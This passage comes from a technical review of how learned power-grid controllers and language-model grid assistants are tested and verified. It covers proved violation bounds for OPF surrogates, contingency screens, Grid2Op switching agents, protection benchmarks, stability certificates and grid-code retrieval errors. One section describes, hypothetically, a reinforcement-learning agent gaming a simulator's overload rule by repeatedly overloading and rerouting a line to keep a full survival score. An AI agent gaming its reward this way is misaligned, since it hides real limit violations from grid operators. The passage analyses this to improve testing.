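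The "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, and direct formulas then give the line currents and generator outputs. The verifier can bound all of these. This design also runs 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional AC-OPF program, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power network. However, the predicted voltages may correspond to slightly different loads from the real ones.

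The team trained each design in two ways. Standard training penalises violations at the sampled operating points. Worst-case training also uses CROWN to calculate an upper bound on each violation over the whole input domain, and adds the average of these bounds to the penalty. Bounds on power depend on bounds on voltage and current. For example, if a voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a current between 1 and 2, their product lies between 0.9 and 2.2. The team therefore penalised voltages and currents first, and generator power only after 300 passes through the training data.

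A verifier checks one threshold at a time, so the team searched for the lowest threshold the verifier could prove. They lowered the upper end of the search range after each proof and raised the lower end after each counterexample or time-out. The final upper end is always a valid bound, but with a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds it may be far above the true worst case.

The table below shows how far generator power could go beyond its limits, in per unit. Each cell gives the largest violation in 5,000 test cases, followed by the proved bound.

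| Buses | Power network, standard | Power network, worst-case training | Voltage network, standard | Voltage network, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 / 2.37 | 0.00 / 1.31 | 0.10 / 68.89 | 0.30 / 0.73 |
| 118 | 0.00 / 6.06 | 0.00 / 1.14 | 1.21 / 70.98 | 1.48 / 2.32 |
| 300 | 0.00 / 29.73 | 0.00 / 16.50 | 3.80 / 171.85 | 3.70 / 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.00 / 38.86 | 0.00 / 4.11 | 0.75 / 3,820 | 0.76 / 4.66 |

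The power networks never broke a generator's power limit in the tests, but even after worst-case training, the proofs allow violations of 1.14 to 16.50 per unit. If one unit is 100 MW, as is usual for these test grids, the largest is 1,650 MW. Such a violation may not exist, but the proofs do not rule it out.

The bound of 3,820 per unit equals 382,000 MW, while the grid's total nominal load is only 13,218 MW. A bound this loose is no use to an operator for learning about the grid. Worst-case training reduced it to 4.66 per unit.

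Giraud and colleagues conclude that their method reduced worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude. The bounds on the voltage networks' violations did fall by about that much, but the violations themselves may not have. On the 118-bus grid, the true worst case lies between 1.21 and 70.98 for the standard voltage network and between 1.48 and 2.32 for the network with worst-case training, so the second network could be safer or slightly more dangerous than the first. Worst-case training clearly made the network much easier to verify, which is useful because an operator can plan around the narrower range.

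The improvement was also smaller for the power networks. The paper's text says that worst-case training cut their generator-power bounds by at least 55%, but the table shows a cut of only about 45% on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids. (The remaining share is 55%, which may explain the slip.)

### When a proved bound still allows a violation

The abstract of the same paper says that the team "successfully verify all operational constraints". A reader could take this to mean that the networks satisfy every limit. It means that the team calculated a bound on how badly the voltage networks could break each one. The bounds on voltages and line currents, in per unit and before and after worst-case training, were:

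| Buses | Generator voltage, power network | Bus voltage, voltage network | Line current, voltage network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 1.09 → 0.02 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
| 118 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300 | 2.33 → 0.10 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793 | 2.83 → 0.09 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

Only the two entries that are zero prove that a network stays within the limits in question. The others are amounts by which it might exceed them.

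A generator-voltage bound of 0.10 per unit is large relative to the European band for 300 to 400 kV, which runs from 0.90 to 1.05. If a team tried to compensate by training the network to stay 0.10 inside each limit, the lower limit would become 1.00 and the upper limit 0.95, leaving no permitted voltage. With the 0.02 bound from the 57-bus grid, the same approach would leave a band from 0.92 to 1.03. The voltage networks have bounds of 0.13 to 0.38, so the approach would not work for any of them under the European limits.

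Giraud and colleagues reply that generator settings are under the operator's control, so a program can clamp them to their limits. They regard grid-wide voltages and line flows as the harder problem, because nobody can set those directly, and accept that a voltage bound of 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use. Clamping does keep a generator within its limits, but if it removes 466 MW of proposed output, other generators have to supply that power, and the proof no longer covers the resulting flows. The imbalances in the clipped DC networks show how large this effect can be. It is safer to have the verifier check a function that includes both the clamp and the rule for sharing out the missing power.

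The voltage network also has a problem with power balance. On the 793-bus grid, the average match between predicted and actual demand at individual loads was 89.5% for active power and 81.7% for reactive power. Worst-case training lowered these figures to 84.9% and 72.0%. Across the whole system, the match after worst-case training was 98.7% for active power and 97.5% for reactive power. The paper describes the global balance as within its acceptable mismatch of 1%, but these system-wide figures fall outside that limit.

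The line-current bounds apply to the voltages that the network predicts. If those voltages correspond to loads other than the actual ones, the real currents will differ from the ones in the proof. An operator could check by running an AC power flow on each proposed dispatch, but would then lose much of the network's speed advantage. Giraud and colleagues plan to extend the bounds to states calculated by a power-flow program, which would address the problem more directly.

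The average bound can also be low when a few generators have large bounds. For the 118-bus voltage network, more than 70% of the generator bounds were below 0.5% of capacity, but one was 10.83%. Worst-case training minimises the mean of the bounds, so it can leave a few large ones. A utility could give the generators with large bounds more weight in training, or keep them under conventional control.

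### A screen that misses nothing on its list

Some neural networks are much easier to verify because of their structure. Under DC power flow, the line limits after every listed outage are linear inequalities, so the set of safe operating points is convex. Any point on a straight line between two safe points is therefore also safe. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Christianson, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a type of neural network whose predicted safe region is always convex too.

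To verify such a screen, the team finds each line's highest flow within the region the network labels safe. Because the region is convex, a standard optimisation program can find the true maximum without splitting. If every maximum is within its line's limit, the screen never labels an unsafe point safe.

If one of the bounds is too high, the team shrinks the region that the surrogate labels safe. One surrogate for the three parallel lines predicts flows 3% too low, so it labels transfers up to 464 MW safe, although the limit is 450 MW. Multiplying the input by 464/450, or about 1.031, before it enters the neural network lowers the cut-off to 450 MW.

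This correction removes more of the region as the number of inputs grows. Shrinking a region by 3% in each of 26 directions removes 55% of its volume, so many safe points would trigger alarms. Christianson and colleagues therefore apply the correction throughout training, so that the network adapts the region's shape to the limits.

In tests on a 39-bus grid with a list of double line outages, ordinary neural networks missed 1% to 3% of the unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 0.5% to 1% of the safe ones. The input-convex networks missed none, raised false alarms on 2% to 5% of safe cases, and were 10 to 20 times faster than checking every limit. If an operator ran an assessment every half hour with the same false-alarm rate, and 98% of cases were safe, there would be about 340 to 860 false alarms a year, or one or two extra full studies a day. That seems like little extra work for catching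 every unsafe case.

The networks can also replace the contingency limits in security-constrained OPF. The simplest version made that calculation nearly ten times faster and raised the average cost of dispatch by no more than 0.1%. It also left about 1% more demand cases without a solution, because it excludes some safe dispatches.

"Missed none" applies only to DC line flows, fixed ratings and the outages on the list. The team removed outages that split the grid and those that broke a limit in more than 90% of cases, reasoning that operators should handle them separately. The screen also gives one result for the whole list, so an alarm does not identify the dangerous outage. The team has to recalculate the correction whenever a line rating falls. With AC power flow, the safe region is not generally convex, so the proof does not apply, and Christianson and colleagues leave the AC case to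 future work.

### Searching for the worst load shedding

The amount of load disconnected can matter more than a limit violation. Some utilities switch off power lines in dangerous fire weather, which lowers the risk of ignition but can leave customers without electricity. Choosing the best lines to switch off can take more than 15 hours of computing, even on a 118-bus grid. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to make this choice quickly, then looked for conditions in which the networks' decisions would disconnect the most load.

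The calculation searches for the grid conditions that lead to the most lost load after the generators have been redispatched to keep that loss as small as possible. This is fairer than counting the load lost immediately after switching, because a real control room would also respond.

To make the problem manageable, the team simplified the AC equations in a way that can only underestimate the loss, and used a search that may stop before it finds the worst conditions. The result is a lower bound, so the worst case is at least this bad. It can disprove a claim that the model never disconnects more than a certain amount, but it cannot prove one. The OPF bounds above, by contrast, are upper bounds on the violation.

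Across three grids and four network sizes, the search always found more load shedding than the worst of 100 random samples. On the 24-bus grid it found about three times as much. But 100 samples is a low standard. On the 118-bus grid, Chevalier and colleagues also discarded samples for which the redispatch had no solution. They attribute those failures to the numerical formulation, but a reviewer should still examine each one because they arose when the network switched off many lines. The team leaves an upper bound on the possible harm to future work.

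### What the proofs assume

All of these OPF proofs assume a fixed topology, so their bounds on line flows no longer apply when a line is out for maintenance. Venzke and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 minutes per network to prepare and solve the problem, so repeating the calculation for all 1,785 topologies in the Slovenian archive would take one laptop about six days. That would be practical, but their average comes from DC grids with at most 300 buses.

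The OPF proofs also check line limits only with all equipment in service, so the insecure 500 MW transfer in the three-line example would pass. An operator who needs N-1 security has to add the limits that apply after each contingency, as the input-convex screen does, which multiplies the work.

The DC proofs do not cover reactive power or voltage. Even the AC proofs describe only a grid in steady state, so they do not cover stability after a fault or limits on how quickly generators can change their output. Proofs about controllers that act repeatedly need a model of how the grid responds over time.

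The assumed range of loads can make a proof both too strict and too narrow. Giraud and colleagues trained and tested on loads with a correlation of 0.75, but their proofs let every load vary independently, so they include cases where one town is at 60% of its nominal load while its neighbour is at 100%. Part of the gap between the test results and the proved bounds may come from load combinations that would never occur. The extra caution is harmless if the proof succeeds, but a refutation may rest on an unrealistic case. The range also leaves out loads below 60% of nominal, which occur on many grids at night.

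A better description of the loads would help. The mixed-integer method accepts any set of linear conditions, so a team could require neighbouring loads to stay within, say, 10 percentage points of each other. If a verifier accepts only a separate range for each input, the team could add a fixed first layer to the model that calculates all the loads from a few regional factors. In either case, the team would need evidence that real loads obey the new conditions.

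Time-outs are less of an obstacle if the team treats "undecided" as a failure and uses the model on a narrower range of inputs. In the two-neuron example, a verifier can prove that loads from 0 to 68 MW and from 77 to 100 MW are safe. The operator could use the surrogate for those loads and a conventional program for the rest. Narrowing the input range worked well for the power networks of Giraud and colleagues. As the range shrank towards a single point, each bound fell to at most 5% of its original value. The bounds for their voltage networks stayed large, which they attribute to the nonlinear formulas and limited computing time.

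Rounding error can invalidate a proof that succeeds by a tiny margin. Optimisation programs usually accept a 0-or-1 switch whose value is slightly off, for instance by 0.00001. If the encoding multiplies that switch by a constant of 100,000, the error grows to 1. Venzke and colleagues used constants of this size when they calculated how far predictions could be from the optimum, and checked afterwards that the conditions still held. The OPF papers do not report a separate margin for rounding. A utility should therefore prove a slightly stricter limit than the one it needs, and rerun every counterexample through the deployed network and the reference simulator. It should also repeat the proof if it converts the network to lower numerical precision, because the converted network is a different function.

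## Testing controllers that act over time

Checking one output tests a single decision, but each decision a controller makes changes the grid for the next one. In the three-line example, suppose 500 MW is flowing to city B and a switching agent opens line 3. Lines 1 and 2 then carry 250 MW each, below their ratings of 350 MW each, so the action passes a check of line loadings. Demand rises through the afternoon while the agent does nothing, which is also permitted. When the flow reaches 720 MW, lines 1 and 2 are overloaded at 360 MW each. With line 3 in service, they would carry 288 MW each and line 3 would carry 144 MW, all within their ratings.

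If operating rules forbid reclosing line 3 for another fifteen minutes, but protection disconnects an overloaded line after ten minutes, line 1 trips. Line 2 then follows, and the city loses its imports. No equipment has failed, and every action was acceptable when the agent took it. To find such sequences, a team has to run the controller in a closed loop with a simulator that responds to each action and returns the next state.

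### Switching agents and the Grid2Op contests

Researchers mostly test switching agents in Grid2Op, an open simulator developed by the French operator RTE. At each step, usually five minutes, the agent receives line loadings, voltages, the topology and timers that show when it may next switch each component. It can open or close a line, or move connections between the busbars of a substation. Grid2Op then solves an AC power flow for the next loads and generation. It allows temporary overloads but can disconnect a line that stays overloaded. In the experiments of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), an episode ends early if unresolved overloads make the grid collapse.

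The Learning to Run a Power Network contests used such simulated grids every year from 2019 to 2023. Entrants earned points mainly for keeping the grid running until the end of the episode, and in later editions also for keeping costs low and using renewable energy. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that most entrants used reinforcement learning, although expert systems and brute-force searches also took several top-three places. A 2019 entry introduced a warning threshold for line loading, below which the agent does nothing, and all later solutions adopted one.

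Waiting until a line reaches the warning level reduces computation, but it conflicts with N-1 security. The baseline agent of Zetto and colleagues acts only when a line reaches 98% of its rating, so it would not act on the insecure 500 MW transfer in the three-line example, where no line is loaded above 67% of its rating.

| Code requirement | What a survival score in Grid2Op covers | What a utility has to add |
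|---|---|---|
| Line loadings now | Persistent overloads, through the disconnections they cause | A count of every overload, with its size and duration |
| N-1 security | Only outages that occur in the episode | Contingency analysis after every step |
| Voltage limits | Voltages are calculated, but survival does not depend on the limits | The operator's voltage band and its time limits |
| Frequency and stability after a fault | Nothing, because each step is a settled state | Dynamic simulation of the fault and of the switching |

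Grid2Op also changes topology in a single step, whereas a real substation carries out a series of breaker operations, and each intermediate arrangement has its own power flows. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) treats this transition as a separate problem that becomes more important as operators switch more often.

### What recent agents achieve

The table gives average survival as a share of the full episode. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common way to train such agents.

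| Test | Episode | Doing nothing | PPO agent | Best agent reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid, Zetto and colleagues | 4 weeks | 10.5% | 40.3% | 98.4% |
| 14-bus grid, Dogoulis and Cordy | 1 week | – | 83% | 100% |
| 36-substation grid, Dogoulis and Cordy | 1 week | – | 69% | 88% or more |
| 118-bus grid with line attacks, Dogoulis and Cordy | 1 week | – | 6% | 36% |

The 98.4% comes from an agent that simulates sequences of future actions before choosing one. It loses 127 of 8,064 steps on average. If its failed episodes ended halfway through, about 1 in 32 episodes failed, which would mean a collapse every two and a half years. The 98.4% is somewhat optimistic because Zetto and colleagues averaged the best result from each of four training runs.

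*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes an agent that uses a neural network to predict the highest line loading after each possible action, then chooses among the most promising actions. On the 14-bus grid, the agent completed all five test weeks, as did a search that simulated every action. But five weeks without a collapse show only that the collapse rate is below about 45% per week, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below one collapse in ten years at the same confidence, a team would need about 30 years of simulated operation without a collapse, or 1,560 independent weeks.

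The 118-bus test comes closest to testing security against outages. A simulated opponent can disconnect up to three lines at once, one in each area of the grid. Dogoulis and Cordy's agent survived for 36 hours on average, and one adapted from a contest winner survived for 60. The test is harsher than N-1 when the opponent disconnects several lines at once, but weaker in that each episode includes only the outages the opponent picks. An agent can therefore survive an episode without being secure against the others.

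Dogoulis and Cordy report reward, survival and decision time, but none of these measures how often the grid was N-1 secure. A utility could measure that directly. Checking every step of a one-week episode against 200 listed outages would take about 80 minutes, assuming the 12 milliseconds per power flow that Manoharan reported for a 300-bus grid.

Survival and N-1 security may even conflict. Zetto and colleagues compared a set of 203 switching actions with one that an N-1 criterion had reduced to 82. The larger set gave the fastest and most stable training, and they suggest that the smaller one can lack the actions an agent needs under extreme congestion.

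### High scores that depend on the simulator's rules

Reinforcement learning finds whatever earns reward, including gaps in the rules. Suppose a simulator disconnects a line after three consecutive steps above its rating. An agent could overload the line for two steps, reroute the power for one step and repeat. The line would be overloaded two-thirds of the time, yet the agent would receive the full survival score. The voltage formula discussed earlier has the same weakness because its timer restarts after every recovery.

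There does not seem to be a documented grid case in which an agent clearly learned such a trick. The closest is in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026), where the controller briefly pushed a line above 120% of its rating during a three-week episode. Grid2Op permits this, so the controller still completed the episode. There is no evidence that it had learned to rely on this tolerance, but the case shows that a completed episode can contain a violation.

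The choice of reward and inputs can widen the gap between what an agent is trained to do and what the grid code requires. Zetto and colleagues trained their best agent with a reward based only on survival, which outperformed more complex rewards. In a separate comparison, an agent that received only line loadings learned faster than agents that received more data. Without voltage measurements, such an agent cannot directly detect a voltage leaving its permitted band.

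*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost based on the share of nodes outside their voltage limits and the share of overloaded lines. This is an improvement, although it lets the agent trade violations of a hard limit for reward. The cost also doesn't reflect how severe each violation is, since a line at 101% of its rating counts the same as one at 190%.

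To test whether an agent's score depends on the simulator's settings, the team can cut the overload tolerance to zero, or move the outages to different times, and score the same agent again without retraining it. A sharp drop in survival would show that the original score depended on those settings.

### Turning a policy into rules that people can read

Reviewers can look for such habits more easily if they can read the policy. Distillation can help by training a simple model to copy a complicated one. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a PPO network on the 14-bus grid, recorded its actions whenever a line was above 85% of its rating, and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to those records. In 100 new three-week episodes, the network completed 37 and the tree 59, compared with 3 for doing nothing.

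The tree first splits on which busbar a particular element is connected to. One branch near the top covers 89.6% of the samples and gives them all the same switching action at substation 8. An engineer can immediately question that rule, for example by asking what happens when substation 8 is under maintenance. The team can also build near-limit test cases for each of the 100 branches, which nobody can do for the paths through a neural network.

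But the tree picks the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states, and it relies mainly on switch positions, whereas the network relies on line loadings. If a utility deployed the network and used the tree to explain it, the explanation would be wrong for more than one decision in five. It makes more sense to validate and deploy the tree itself. A readable controller can still be unsafe. The tree failed to complete 41 of the 100 episodes and was the controller that pushed a line above 120%.

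### Compliance tests for learned plant controllers

A controller inside a wind farm or battery acts within milliseconds, so five-minute power flows cannot test it. It has to pass the same connection tests as any other controller, but with more cases, because a neural network can pass at two test points and behave differently between them. The team should also freeze the network's parameters before testing, because further learning in service would change the controller that passed.

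The fault ride-through test applies a voltage dip that stays just above the required curve and checks that the plant remains connected. A conventional controller might need a few dozen cases. For a learned controller, a team could run 6,000, combining 15 dip depths, 5 durations, 4 fault types, 5 levels of grid strength and 4 levels of plant output. If each simulation takes two minutes, one processor needs a little over eight days. The set should include two dips in quick succession, because a breaker often recloses onto a fault that is still there. If the learned controller has internal memory, the first dip can change its response to the second.

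The frequency-response test applies a change in frequency and measures the change in power. Under EU Regulation 2016/631, a plant must reduce its output when frequency rises above a threshold that the operator sets between 50.2 and 50.5 Hz. The required cut depends on the droop, which is the frequency change, as a share of nominal, that would call for a 100% change in power:

cut (%) = 100 × (f − threshold) / (50 × droop)

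With a threshold of 50.2 Hz and a droop of 5% (2.5 Hz on a 50 Hz system), a rise to 50.7 Hz requires a 20% cut in output (0.5/2.5). A neural network that fits this droop line well on average could still raise output at 50.3 Hz, which would worsen the disturbance. The team should test small steps, slow ramps and noisy measurements across the whole range, and check the delay as well as the final value.

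Electromagnetic-transient (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage and current waveforms on all three phases, typically in steps of microseconds. Simpler dynamic simulation represents each waveform by its size and angle, which can hide fast interactions between an inverter's controls and the grid. The EMT model should run the controller's deployed code, including its measurement filters and reduced numerical precision. Weak-grid cases matter most, because in them the plant's own current noticeably changes the voltage the controller measures.

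In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the physical controller to a simulator that calculates the grid's response in real time. The controller receives electrical signals as it would in the plant, and its commands go back into the simulation. This exposes delays that a software test can miss. If the neural network takes 5 milliseconds to respond and the plant can oscillate at 30 Hz, the correction arrives 54 degrees of a cycle late (360 × 30 × 0.005). A control loop with a 45-degree phase margin at that frequency would become unstable, even though the neural network's outputs are the same ones that passed in software.

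Tests on the finished plant can confirm some of this, for example by feeding its controller a false frequency signal. But staged faults, which short-circuit the real grid, are expensive and can endanger the system, and many utilities are moving away from them, according to *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by PSRC, a committee of the engineering association IEEE. Most ride-through evidence therefore depends on the simulator, and the team should compare the simulated waveforms with recordings of real disturbances.

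### Learned protection

Protection relays disconnect faulty equipment. Engineers judge them on dependability, which means tripping whenever there is a fault, and security, which means not tripping when there is none. This meaning of "security" is different from N-1 security. A more sensitive relay catches more faults but also trips more often without cause, and the faster a relay has to act, the harder it is to make it both dependable and secure.

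PSRC describes a neural network already in use for a narrow protection task, detecting whether the arc left after a single-phase trip has gone out so that the line can reclose. It is much more sceptical about replacing relays that work, because even a 99.9% success rate could mean dozens of wrong operations a day across a major grid.

Faults are too rare for field data to show quickly that a relay is reliable. Figures that PSRC cites for the State Grid Corporation of China imply one fault a year for every 310 km of line, so a 50 km line has one about every six years. Showing that a relay misses fewer than 1 fault in 1,000 takes 2,995 independent faults without a miss, which is about as many as the company's entire 620,000 km of line has in a year and a half. PSRC asks for tests on at least two critical scenarios with real data. That seems very little, since PSRC expects in the same report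 that learned relays will need many more test cases than the thousands used for conventional ones.

*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) is a public test based on EMT simulations of four grids from 20 to 345 kV. A model receives 50 milliseconds of waveforms and performs tasks such as detecting a fault, identifying its type or estimating its position on the line. The team kept all windows from each simulated event in the same data set to prevent the kind of leakage described earlier. They tested the models under similar conditions, under changed conditions on the same grid, and on other grids.

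Fault detection had a balanced accuracy of 0.83 to 0.95, which is the average of the share of fault windows caught and the share of fault-free windows passed. But on two of the grids, the selected models missed 19% to 26% of the fault windows. Some of these misses are delays in detecting a fault rather than missed faults, because windows start every 5 milliseconds, which gives a relay several chances, and a window counts as faulty even if the fault fills only its last few milliseconds. Delays also matter when a relay has to act within a fraction of a second.

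Some models failed completely under changed conditions. In several tests, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) missed almost no faults, but it also reported faults in nearly all fault-free windows, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.5. On a simple double-line grid, the learned model scored 0.499 and a current threshold scored 0.916. Oelhaf and colleagues don't conclude that conventional protection is better in general, but a utility should always include its existing method in the comparison.

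Locating faults was harder, with a typical error of 16% to 24% of the line's length, or 16 to 24 km on a 100 km line. On the double-line grid, the error fell from 16.1% to 5.2% under the changed conditions. This is weak evidence of robustness because those tests used one fixed operating point and only five fault positions, which probably made them easier.

Detection often transferred to new grids without retraining, with scores of 0.87 to 0.98, but the score fell to about 0.5 when a model trained at 345 kV used measurements from one end of a line on a lower-voltage grid. Location estimates on new grids were hardly better than always guessing the average position.

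EvEMTBench leaves out two tests that a relay engineer would want. Its fault-detection task has no harmless switching events, so the false-alarm rates do not show whether a relay would trip when someone energises a transformer. The measurements, whether from one end of a line or both, also come only from the line known to be faulty, so the benchmark does not test whether a relay can recognise a fault on a neighbouring line, which that line's relay should clear.

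### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely trigger a failure that requires several conditions at once. Suppose a controller fails only when demand is in its top 5%, wind is in its bottom 5%, and one particular line out of 200 trips within a certain ten minutes of the day. If these conditions are independent and one line trips each day, a random day has about a 1 in 11.5 million chance of meeting them all.

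In a failure search, the team measures how close each simulation came to a limit and changes the disturbances to reduce that margin. The margin could be the smallest gap between any line's loading and its rating during the episode. If a demand rise at 16:00 cuts the margin from 30 MW to 12 MW, the search tries similar cases until the margin becomes negative. The tool described by Li and colleagues starts from many points at once, follows the gradient of the margin and returns disturbances to the permitted range if they leave it. If the simulator does not provide gradients, the team can use methods that need only the margins, such as the cross-entropy method described earlier.

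A counterexample is solid evidence once someone has reproduced it in the reference simulator and confirmed that the disturbance is realistic. It does not show how often the failure would occur, because the search selects cases for their severity.

Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. The search may have stopped at a case that is worse than all its neighbours but not the worst overall. This is likely with switching agents, because a tiny change in load can trigger a different action and make the margin jump. The wide gap between the search and proof results on the 2,869-bus grid, described earlier, shows how much a search can leave unresolved. A team can at least test its search by planting a known flaw in a copy of the controller. If the search misses that flaw, finding no others is very weak evidence that none exist.

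### Reachability and stability certificates

Proving how a controller behaves over time requires a mathematical model of the grid's response. Reachability analysis starts with a range of starting states, calculates a range that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If no range crosses a limit, the system stays safe for the number of steps calculated, from any state in the starting range.

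The errors can grow quickly. Suppose a controller removes 60% of a voltage deviation e at each step, so the next deviation is e − 0.6e, and e starts anywhere between −1% and 1%. After five steps the true deviation is at most 0.01%. A verifier that treats the two occurrences of e as independent multiplies the range by 1.6 at each step and gets a bound of 10.5%. The linear relaxations discussed in the last section keep track of the fact that both terms depend on the same e, which largely avoids this problem, but the bounds for nonlinear systems still lose some precision at every step.

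A Lyapunov function avoids following the system step by step. It gives each state x a value V(x), somewhat like stored energy, that is zero at the desired operating point and positive everywhere else. The verifier tries to prove that

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(x), with κ between 0 and 1

for every state x with V(x) below some level ρ. It must also show that the next state stays inside the range being analysed. The value then keeps shrinking, so the system settles. If disturbances such as load changes can add up to ν at each step, V can build up only to ν/κ. With ν = 0.02 and κ = 0.1 that is 0.2, so the argument works if ρ is at least 0.2.

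A barrier certificate shows that the system never leaves a safe set, but not that it settles. It uses a function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge, and requires h to fall no faster than α × h. For a minimum voltage of 0.90, h could be v − 0.90. With α = 0.5 per second, the voltage may fall by at most 0.01 per second at 0.92 and may not fall at all at 0.90.

Published proofs of this kind cover much smaller systems than the OPF proofs do. The introductory examples by Li and colleagues use one state variable for reachability and two for a Lyapunov function. The exhaustive checks by Han, Xu and Zhang, described earlier, were also limited to small systems.

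Even the standard 39-bus test grid has ten generators. With one angle and one speed for each, the model has 20 state variables, not counting voltage controls or inverters. Halving the range of every variable creates about a million regions for the verifier to check, and halving them again creates about a trillion. For now, full certificates seem realistic for a single plant connected to a simplified grid, though such a proof would not cover interactions among many controllers.

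Switching between topologies also makes stability harder to prove, because each topology has its own dynamics. Even if two topologies are both stable, each with its own Lyapunov function, a controller that switches between them at the wrong moments can make oscillations grow. A stability proof for a switching controller therefore needs either one Lyapunov function that decreases in every permitted topology or a minimum time between switches long enough for the oscillations to die down.

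## Testing language-model assistants

A control-room assistant built on a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text) receives whatever an operator types and returns prose, code or a list of steps. Engineers cannot state the range of its inputs and outputs as they can for a plant controller, which receives measurements and returns commands.

### What the assistants do, and why no proof covers them

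Operators can use an assistant to look up a procedure or grid-code clause, summarize a large number of alarms, set up and run a simulation, or propose an action. To answer questions about documents, most assistants rely on retrieval, in which a search program finds passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input. The answer then need not depend on what the model learned in training. For simulations, the model writes the input for a conventional solver and explains the result. *GridMind* (2025) describes one agent that runs AC optimal power flow and another that simulates the loss of each transmission element and ranks the most critical ones.

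Rojas and colleagues distinguish read tools, which fetch or calculate something, from write tools, which change something, for instance by sending a control command. They recommend requiring simulation, rule checks or human approval before any write tool runs.

A proof needs a defined input domain, and nobody can define one for free text. No range of values covers every way of asking about high voltage. If five words in a question can each be chosen from three common options, the question has 243 versions, not counting typing errors or pasted alarm logs. The retrieved passages and the earlier conversation are also inputs. The output is just as hard to specify, because a program can't check whether arbitrary prose is correct by evaluating an inequality.

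A team can narrow the assistant's job so that part of the work has a defined input domain again. If the assistant only fills in a form with the node, voltage and duration, a conventional program can apply the limit, and engineers can test that program over its whole input range. They then only have to test whether the assistant fills in the form correctly.

### One voltage question and four errors

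The tutorial by Rojas and colleagues includes a question about an illustrative clause, "Sec. 7.3.1", which should not be read as a rule in force. The clause requires the steady-state voltage at a connection point to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. If the voltage stays above 1.05 for more than 60 seconds, the operator must curtail local generation. The question is about a node that has been at 1.062 for 90 seconds because of midday solar output. The search returns the clause, and the model correctly answers that the operator must curtail, citing the section.

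An independent check repeats each step without the language model. Someone first confirms from a register of current documents that the section is in force and applies to this connection point. A short program then applies the two thresholds to the recorded voltage. It should use the recording rather than the "90 seconds" in the question, because a brief dip below 1.05 may have restarted the timer. The clause doesn't specify how much to curtail, so that requires a power-flow calculation. If each megawatt of curtailment lowers the voltage by 0.004, the operator needs to curtail at least 3 MW, since 2 MW would leave the voltage at 1.054.

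The assistant could go wrong at any of these steps, and each error needs its own test.

| Error | In the voltage question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated clause | The search returns the limits for another voltage level | Score the clause number and version separately from the answer |
| Right clause, wrongly applied | The answer says that 90 seconds is too short to require action | Supply the clause and vary the facts around each threshold |
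| Correct plan, wrongly passed to the simulator | The plan cuts 3 MW, but the input file cuts 3 kW | Compare the case that the simulator ran with the case in the plan |
| Claim that no calculation supports | "Curtailing 2 MW will be enough", with no power flow behind it | Trace every claim to a logged result, and repeat the question with the solver switched off |

### Finding the right clause

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* that a standard retrieved by an assistant may be the wrong version or apply to a different region or voltage level. Such a mismatch can reverse the answer. For example, under the European voltage ranges described earlier, 1.062 per unit is too high at a 400 kV connection point but acceptable at a 220 kV one.

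In *GridCodex*, a Huawei paper, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured retrieval on 148 questions about four sets of grid rules. They recorded how often the first 30 passages contained the text needed for the answer, and how faithful the answer was to the retrieved passages. They also scored answer quality from 0 to 1.

| Rules | Needed text found, plain search | Faithfulness, plain search | Quality, no search | Quality, plain search | Quality, GridCodex |
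|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 18% | 0.978 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.946 |
| Netherlands | 10% | 0.978 | 0.602 | 0.519 | 0.852 |
| European Union | 10% | 0.941 | 0.602 | 0.645 | 0.843 |
| Bangladesh | 0% | 0.984 | 0.784 | 0.805 | 0.877 |

For Bangladesh, plain search never found the needed text, yet its answers had the highest faithfulness score in the table. An answer can be faithful to the wrong clause, so a utility should not accept a high faithfulness score as evidence that the search works. On two of the four sets, plain search also gave worse answers than no search.

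GridCodex adds definitions of technical terms to each question and translates it into English before searching. It found the needed text for 90% to 100% of the questions. The quality scores deserve some caution because the same language model wrote and graded the final answers, although it had reference answers from experts.

In a utility's own test, the document library should include superseded versions of some clauses, and some questions should have no answer in the library. The only correct response to those questions is that the evidence is insufficient.

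### Applying the clause

To isolate errors in applying a clause, the team gives the assistant the correct clause and varies the facts slightly. The voltage may be 1.049 or 1.051 per unit, or given in kilovolts, and the duration may be 59 or 61 seconds, or missing. A program that encodes the clause supplies the expected answers.

Published results suggest that language models are particularly weak at handling questions that lack information needed for an answer. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models, without tools, on 200 hand-written power-system questions. The models correctly handled only 41% of the questions with missing information, compared with 78% of the answerable questions in the same category.

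The models did worst at identifying violations of voltage, loading and reactive-power limits, with 21.75% correct. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 62.5%. These figures understate what a well-built assistant could do, because many of the questions required a power-flow calculation that a real assistant would leave to a solver, and seven of the ten models were fairly small open models. Missed violations and false alarms both counted as wrong answers, so the scores don't show how often the models missed a violation.

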